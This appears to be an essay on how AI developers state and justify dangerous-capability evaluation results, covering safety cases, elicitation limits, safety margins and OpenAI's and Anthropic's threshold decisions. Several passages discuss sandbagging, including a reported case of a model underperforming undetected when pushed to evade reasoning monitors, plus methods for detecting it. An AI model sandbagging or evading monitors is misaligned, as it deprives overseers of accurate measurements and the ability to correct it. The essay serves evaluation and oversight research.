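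A verdict also makes its author accountable. According to Popper, a theory is more informative the more it forbids. He thought that palmists and soothsayers deserve no credit when their prophecies come true, because the prophecies are too vague to fail. Similarly, a claim about a model with enough conditions may never be wrong, and readers may reasonably question its usefulness. Suppose that a gang uses Heron 2 in April to take over a bank's network. A developer that wrote "Heron 2 cannot carry out a network intrusion" would have to admit that it was wrong, but a developer that published the long paragraph about Heron 2 would have nothing to correct, because the bank was not one of the five simulated networks and the gang may have used more tokens or fine-tuned the model.

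There is also some evidence that authors find it easier to state a paper's limitations than to have its conclusion independently checked. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, and nine discussed limitations or remaining risks substantively. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The study was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%.

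A yes-or-no rule does not require a yes-or-no claim about ability. A driving examiner passes or fails each candidate, but a pass does not mean that the driver cannot crash. Similarly, a company could adopt a policy of releasing a model only if the model fails in all of 299 independent runs of a specified procedure. The company would still have to decide whether 299 runs are enough, but it could do so openly, and "pass" would have a definite meaning.

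The argument from accountability is stronger, but it relies on a flat verdict being more definite than it is. After the attack on the bank, the developer could say that "carry out" meant without human help, or that the bank's defences were unusually poor. Popper held that a severe test requires a theory definite enough that nobody can quietly add new assumptions. "Cannot carry out a network intrusion" does not meet this requirement. The conditional claim about Heron 2 rules out less but comes much closer to meeting it, and a rival laboratory with the same set-up could check the claim by repeating the runs, which could expose a false report.

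That still leaves the developer blameless after the bank attack. The developer can fix this by publishing a prediction next to the record, such as "We expect that no group with moderate hacking skills will use Heron 2 to take over a real company's network before the end of the year." One confirmed case would show that the developer was wrong. STREAM's falsification conditions do something similar for a company's overall conclusion. A prediction also handles Salmon's problem more honestly, because the developer openly makes a claim about the future and has to give reasons for it. Neither Popper nor Salmon proposed pairing a record with a prediction, but doing so meets Popper's demand for claims that can fail, and it avoids presenting a guess as a test result.

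A flat "cannot" is justified when the reason for it covers every possible elicitation. A model with no connection to any network cannot send an email, however clever the prompt. This follows from how the system works, so it does not depend on 100 failed attempts to send one. It does assume that the isolation is real, which was not the case in Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

### What can go wrong with "survived"

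"Survived" suggests a severe test even if the test was weak. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo could not exploit a buffer overflow survived Meta's original test because the model could not run any code. A filter that ten unmotivated volunteers attacked for an afternoon has also survived testing. Readers can't judge a test's severity from the word, and knowing that testing took many hours may not help them much more. A developer that doesn't know how often its testers would have found a real weakness should say so.

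Developers can also produce a "survived testing" result by retesting patched versions until one passes and reporting only that one. If testers break a filter nine times, the company patches it each time, and nobody breaks the tenth version in the following week, the company can truthfully say that its filter survived a week of expert attacks. Readers would interpret that result differently if they knew about the earlier versions, so the report needs to include those failures, even though they are not failures of the final version.

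Readers drop qualifiers, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's scores even though ARC Prize had published the harness labels. Authors drop them too, as *Frontier Lag* showed in its audit of abstracts. "Survived 4,720 hours of attacks by 183 people" can become "survived thousands of hours of attacks" and then "unbreakable." Conditional wording does not prevent this, but it lets a careful reader trace the mistake. Philosophy cannot settle whether ordinary readers draw different conclusions from "cannot" and "survived"; that requires experiments on readers.

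Writers can at least make the conditions harder to remove. A journalist can cut the brackets from "The filter is robust (see the appendix for test conditions)" and still have a complete sentence. In "183 people tried for two months and none found a universal jailbreak," the test is part of the main statement. Cutting the numbers leaves "people tried and none found a universal jailbreak," which is vaguer but still describes a test.

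## Using a conditional result to decide about real attackers and later methods

Heron 2's 100 failed runs do not tell its developer whether to release the model. The testers attacked five simulated networks with the tools they had, whereas the release decision concerns real companies, real criminals and methods that nobody has invented yet. To get from "not found under these conditions" to "acceptable to release", the developer needs four premises:

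1. The developer has considered every serious way of causing harm with the model.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones.
3. The testers got at least as much out of the model as any relevant attacker could.
4. Nothing relevant will change while the model is in use.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the first three and argue that regulators should make companies publish and defend them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use versions of all four. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. The claim about Heron 2 is narrower because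 it excludes attackers who have the weights or can fine-tune the model, so it also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose Heron 2's developer thought only about gangs that use the model to break into networks. A gang that got in by other means could still use the model to search a million stolen documents for the ones worth a ransom, and we can't tell from the 100 runs how well that would work. Barnett and Thiergart think a company may be able to show that it has covered every threat from misuse, provided it can find every misuse that malicious people could find. As with elicitation, this is harder if those people work for a state, and harder still for a model that acts on its own and may notice opportunities that no person has noticed.

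The second premise concerns proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. A proxy supports a claim of safety only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that might survive on the internet by earning money and copying itself. Their proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs. A model that failed at this might still earn money some other way. Heron 2's simulated networks have a similar weakness because they contain no employees. A gang could have the model write an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password, which takes little of the skill the testers measured.

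To support the third premise, Clymer and colleagues want developers to fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and show that it still fails. They consider this stronger negative evidence than reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen strategies that the model tries. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also fail to elicit a capability, because the developer may have too few examples or the model's best strategy may look nothing like a person's. Heron 2's developer gave neither version any extra training in hacking, so its claim falls short of this standard.

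The fourth premise can fail even if nobody attacks the model. A system that keeps learning in use might be unable to help with a biological weapon at first, then work out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. More often, people outside the company will find a better way to use an unchanged model.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can put a probability on each part of a safety case and combine the probabilities. If the four premises are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The developer would need about 99.975% confidence in each premise to have 99.9% confidence in the whole argument. A false premise removes the reason for believing that a catastrophe is unlikely, though it does not make one likely. The premises are probably not independent, because a team that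 misunderstands how criminals work is likely to overlook threats and also choose poor proxies.

### A rule for unjustified premises

Companies usually treat a failed search as permission to go ahead, but it would not be enough under the rule that Barnett and Thiergart propose. Regulators would stop development, and some deployments, if tests showed that a model was too likely to be dangerous, or if the company did not list and justify its assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications. For high-risk systems, development would continue only if the assumptions were very likely to be true. The company would also publish its assumptions unless doing so was dangerous, for example by showing criminals a new method.

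Barnett and Thiergart also think companies can't currently justify many of these assumptions, including the assumption that they have fully elicited what a model could do on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore stop work on any high-risk model whose safety case relied on evaluations to rule out autonomous harm. They accept that evaluations provide useful information even when the assumptions aren't justified, but they say companies shouldn't then use the results to argue that a model is safe.

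Barnett and Thiergart extend the argument to decisions about training the next model. Companies look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method can show that the precursor must come first, or that it will appear early enough in training for a periodic test to catch it before the dangerous capability appears. The two might appear together if both depend on a third factor.

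One difficulty with the rule is that the premises are almost as hard to prove for a weak model as for a powerful one. Nobody has listed every threat from GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, yet Clymer and colleagues reasonably consider it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The premises need less support when the model is far from dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart apply their "very high probability" test only to high-risk systems, which helps, but someone still has to decide which systems are high-risk.

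Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect these arguments to stop working as models improve. A model that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Its developer would then need to argue something else, for example that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would not attempt it.

### Standing in for people and for models

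*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two problems in the claim that "the testers got at least as much out of the model as an attacker could". In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, a specially prompted or trained version of the model stands in for the model itself, in case real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. In both cases, the stand-in must be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

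The bound on people is easier to defend because it depends on a comparison of labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the terrorists likely to act alone and probably be more skilled. The comparison is less favourable for Heron 2's developer, whose two penetration testers spent 120 hours in total, while a gang of five working full time for four weeks would spend 800. The testers are more skilled and have a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, but the developer would have to argue that these advantages outweigh the difference in hours.

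No red team can match the combined efforts of everyone in the world who experiments with AI models. Redwood Research argues that this matters less than it seems, because a lone attacker learns about new methods mostly from publications, which the red team can also read. The red team can keep up with that attacker if it repeats the evaluation as methods improve.

No similar comparison exists for a model that may be sandbagging, since nobody knows how much it is holding back. A developer could start with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow every instruction. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because the reluctance would show up in many training tasks. But a model that underperformed only on a few important tests might still do so after this training.

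Redwood Research suggests looking for signs of such selective sandbagging, like a score below the trend from earlier models, or failures on easy questions by a model that answers hard ones. If a model held back on only a few tasks, its results would look odd, and if it held back on many, the engineers trying to improve it would probably train the behavior away. This reasoning is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a tool that reads a model's internal activity.

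The post also argues that the models of its time were unlikely to sandbag selectively because they could barely do the reasoning required. That argument has weakened, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence that Astra can sandbag, not that it chooses to.

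A developer that can't rule out sandbagging can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measuring it on another. This works only if a model that would sandbag during measurement would also sandbag during training, where the developer can correct it. Suppose the developer splits ten tasks evenly between the two sets, and the model underperforms only on the task that tests whether it would collude with other AI systems. If that task is in the measurement set, the developer has no chance to correct the underperformance during training.

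Training also needs a way to recognise good performance. Human demonstrations may not provide one, because models can succeed in ways people don't. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than it could with its own methods. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit, but a model could deliberately avoid trying its best strategies so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research thinks developers could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it did.

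As a positive control, a developer can test its elicitation on models it has built to underperform. Redwood Research describes this approach in work by Greenblatt and colleagues on password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Testers try to recover the ability without the password, then compare their result with the performance that the password unlocks. As with other trained controls, a model that learned the behaviour by itself might respond differently, though Redwood Research thinks several varied examples would largely address this concern. The comparison also can't reveal an ability that nobody knows how to unlock.

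### A margin for later elicitation

A developer that is unsure how well it elicited a model's capabilities can require stronger evidence than a failed test. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model is far from having the dangerous capability. Heron 2's 100 failures can't show this margin, because a model that nearly took over every network would get the same score as one that never found the login page. To measure the distance, testers need easier versions of the task and separate tests of its parts.

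Suppose Heron 2's developer goes back and fills this gap. It fine-tunes a new copy on recordings of professional attacks and tests it on a wide range of hacking tasks. The testers sort the tasks by how long a skilled person would need, with each band covering times four times as long as the one before:

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% |
| 4–16 minutes | 95% |
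| 16–64 minutes | 85% |
| 1–4 hours | 55% |
| 4–17 hours | 15% |
| 17–68 hours | 0% |

Adding up the success rates gives a level L of 3.5. Because each band is four times as long as the last, the level converts to a time horizon of

H = 4ᴸ minutes,

which is 128 minutes, or about 2.1 hours. (METR's time horizon uses a different calculation, so the two are not interchangeable.) The five office networks belong in the last band, where the model still never succeeds, but the developer can now see how far short it falls.

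Before the test, the developer decided that level 5 was the lowest at which a moderately skilled gang could plausibly use a model to take over a company's network. A model reaches level 5 if, for example, it completes every task in the first five bands and none in the sixth. The developer then adjusts the measured score for chance and for better elicitation over the next six months:

| | Level | Horizon |
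|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 3.50 | 2.1 hours |
| 95% upper limit on the score | 3.75 | 3.0 hours |
| Upper limit plus six months of better elicitation | 4.75 | 12 hours |
| Threshold | 5.00 | 17 hours |

The adjusted level is below the threshold, so the developer's rule allows it to release Heron 2 for six months to customers with ordinary paid access.

The decision depends heavily on the allowance for better elicitation, which here is one level (a fourfold rise in the horizon). On AISI's cyber tasks, a 20-fold increase in the token budget raised the horizon about sevenfold, or 1.4 levels. If a gang could pay for 20 times Heron 2's limit of 50 million tokens and got the same gain, the adjusted level would be 5.15, or about 21 hours, and the developer should not release the model, even though its measured score would be unchanged.

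The developer should therefore explain how it chose the allowance. It could rerun the tests on its previous model with the best methods available six months after that model's release, and see how much the score had risen. One earlier model is weak evidence, but using it is better than choosing the allowance after seeing how much room is left.

An adjusted score above the threshold would not prove that Heron 2 is dangerous, so the developer might reasonably delay the release while it builds a more realistic test. But the developer would be under pressure to build a test that the model fails, so outside experts should approve the new test and its threshold before anyone runs it.

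### When the claim lapses

The margin also gives the claim an expiry date. The upper limit of 3.75 leaves 1.25 levels before the threshold, and if better elicitation adds one level every six months, attackers would reach the threshold after about seven and a half months. If methods improved twice as fast, they would reach it in less than four. The developer could write:

> We judge that a criminal group with paid access and moderate hacking skills is unlikely to take over a company's network with Heron 2 before 3 September. We will withdraw this judgement before that date if any of the listed changes occurs.

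Clymer and colleagues similarly tie a safety case to a "deployment window" and want regulators to reassess the system before extending it, as they do with certificates in other industries. They also recommend that auditors keep checking whether the case still holds and revoke approval if it doesn't. A date is not enough by itself, because an important change can happen the week after release. For Heron 2, the list could include these changes:

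| Change | Why the claim lapses | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a much better scaffold | The testers no longer match the attackers | Repeat the tests with the new scaffold |
| Attackers can afford longer runs than the allowance assumed | The model might succeed with more tokens | Test at the larger budget |
| The developer lets customers fine-tune the model | The claim excludes attackers who can do this | Test what customers could train it to do before offering the service |
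| The developer updates the model | The claim describes the old version | Test the new version |
| Someone steals the weights, or the developer releases them | Attackers can use every later method without supervision | Make a new assessment that covers these attackers |

Most of these changes are manageable while the weights are secure. The developer can rerun its tests, notice that other people could now use the model to cause harm, and withdraw it. Redwood Research argues for periodic testing on the condition that the weights are secure. Once the weights are public, people can still learn of a danger from a new test, but nobody can recall the copies. A developer that plans to release weights therefore needs a safety margin large enough to cover such changes for as long as people might use the model.

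The developer can also introduce a new scaffold. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Results from short test runs don't automatically apply to agents that work continuously.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a company can act before settling a capability claim. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

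OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions.

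"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "can", and acting on it is more cautious. The company could not complete an inability argument and would not wait for proof that the model had the capability. Anthropic had made a similar decision a year earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave weapon-makers enough help to require its ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them.

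OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that Astra has the relevant capability only on a condition, "with the right tools and access". The published benchmark results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI offers for defensive security work, not from the default version.

The evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra got five attempts at each flaw, and one full success earned full marks for that flaw. OpenAI warned that Astra's training data might have included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

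To check whether the ability extended to unfamiliar flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser's protections and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. Concluding that Astra could attack "many" critical systems still means generalising from these targets, but if that conclusion is wrong, OpenAI would mostly lose time and customers.

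The same system card shows how narrow or wide a margin can be in practice. OpenAI tested Astra against preliminary thresholds for Critical biological capability, using proxy tasks that do not involve making anything dangerous:

| Proxy task | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 | – |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
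| Predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how viruses of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra missed every threshold, but by very different amounts. On the virus shells, its score was about three-quarters of the way from a simple baseline's 0.288 to the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as Astra, at 0.529. The helpful-only model did better than Astra on two tasks and worse on one, which is a good reason to test both.

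OpenAI says that thresholds are difficult to set for three of these tasks, and it based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It defends using the protein task as a proxy by arguing that the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. The second premise requires this reasoning, and the word "may" is appropriate here.

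Another test shows how a proxy can go wrong. OpenAI asked models to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". Astra, the stronger model, scored 0% on this test, while Sol had scored 7.6%. A break in the trend like this might suggest sandbagging, but it is weak evidence because the test has known faults. OpenAI has retired the test.

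OpenAI turned off the classifiers that protect the released product for outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. It also revised its wording after publication, and a note from 9 September adds that finding no failures in Astra's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 would have left out both the uncertainty of that judgment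 and the possible help to these attackers.

Anthropic made the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5 in July. For the later Sonnet 5.5, it again assumed CB-1 capabilities and used the same chemical and biological protections as for Opus 5. Treating a model as having a capability is a decision about precautions and doesn't require proof, so it is easier to justify than a statement that the model does or doesn't have the capability.

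Anthropic sometimes also names the attacker in the claim. In the Sonnet 5 card, it describes the model's help as limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and adds that it is uncertain. On automated AI research, it supports its conclusion by noting that Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

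The threshold can change as well as the model. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reworded CB-2, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The earlier description concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, some models might meet the old description and not the new one, because a model could give a team a lot of help without replacing its best specialists. A report that a model is below a threshold should therefore specify the version of the threshold.

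The tests need updating too. Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, which came from human-run and automated evaluations. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026. An old test can still be good, but using it on a newer model assumes that it is still hard enough and still measures the right thing.

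### Ratings of company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was how well a company shows that its elicitation is thorough enough to match real attackers. Five companies scored zero on this criterion, while OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no specific numbers.

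The companies did worse on planning for later methods. No company scored above 50% for explaining how fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar improvements affect its assessments, and seven scored 10% or less. Seven also scored 10% or less for specifying how often they would repeat their evaluations. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified a fixed interval and an amount of additional computing power that would trigger a new evaluation. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

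These scores measure what companies wrote in their policies. A company may test more or less carefully than its policy requires. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and some scores may be out of date because Anthropic has since revised its policy. Outsiders would have more evidence if someone independent repeated the tests, but only Anthropic, with 50%, and OpenAI, with 25%, stood out on that criterion, and both left the decision to allow it to their own discretion.
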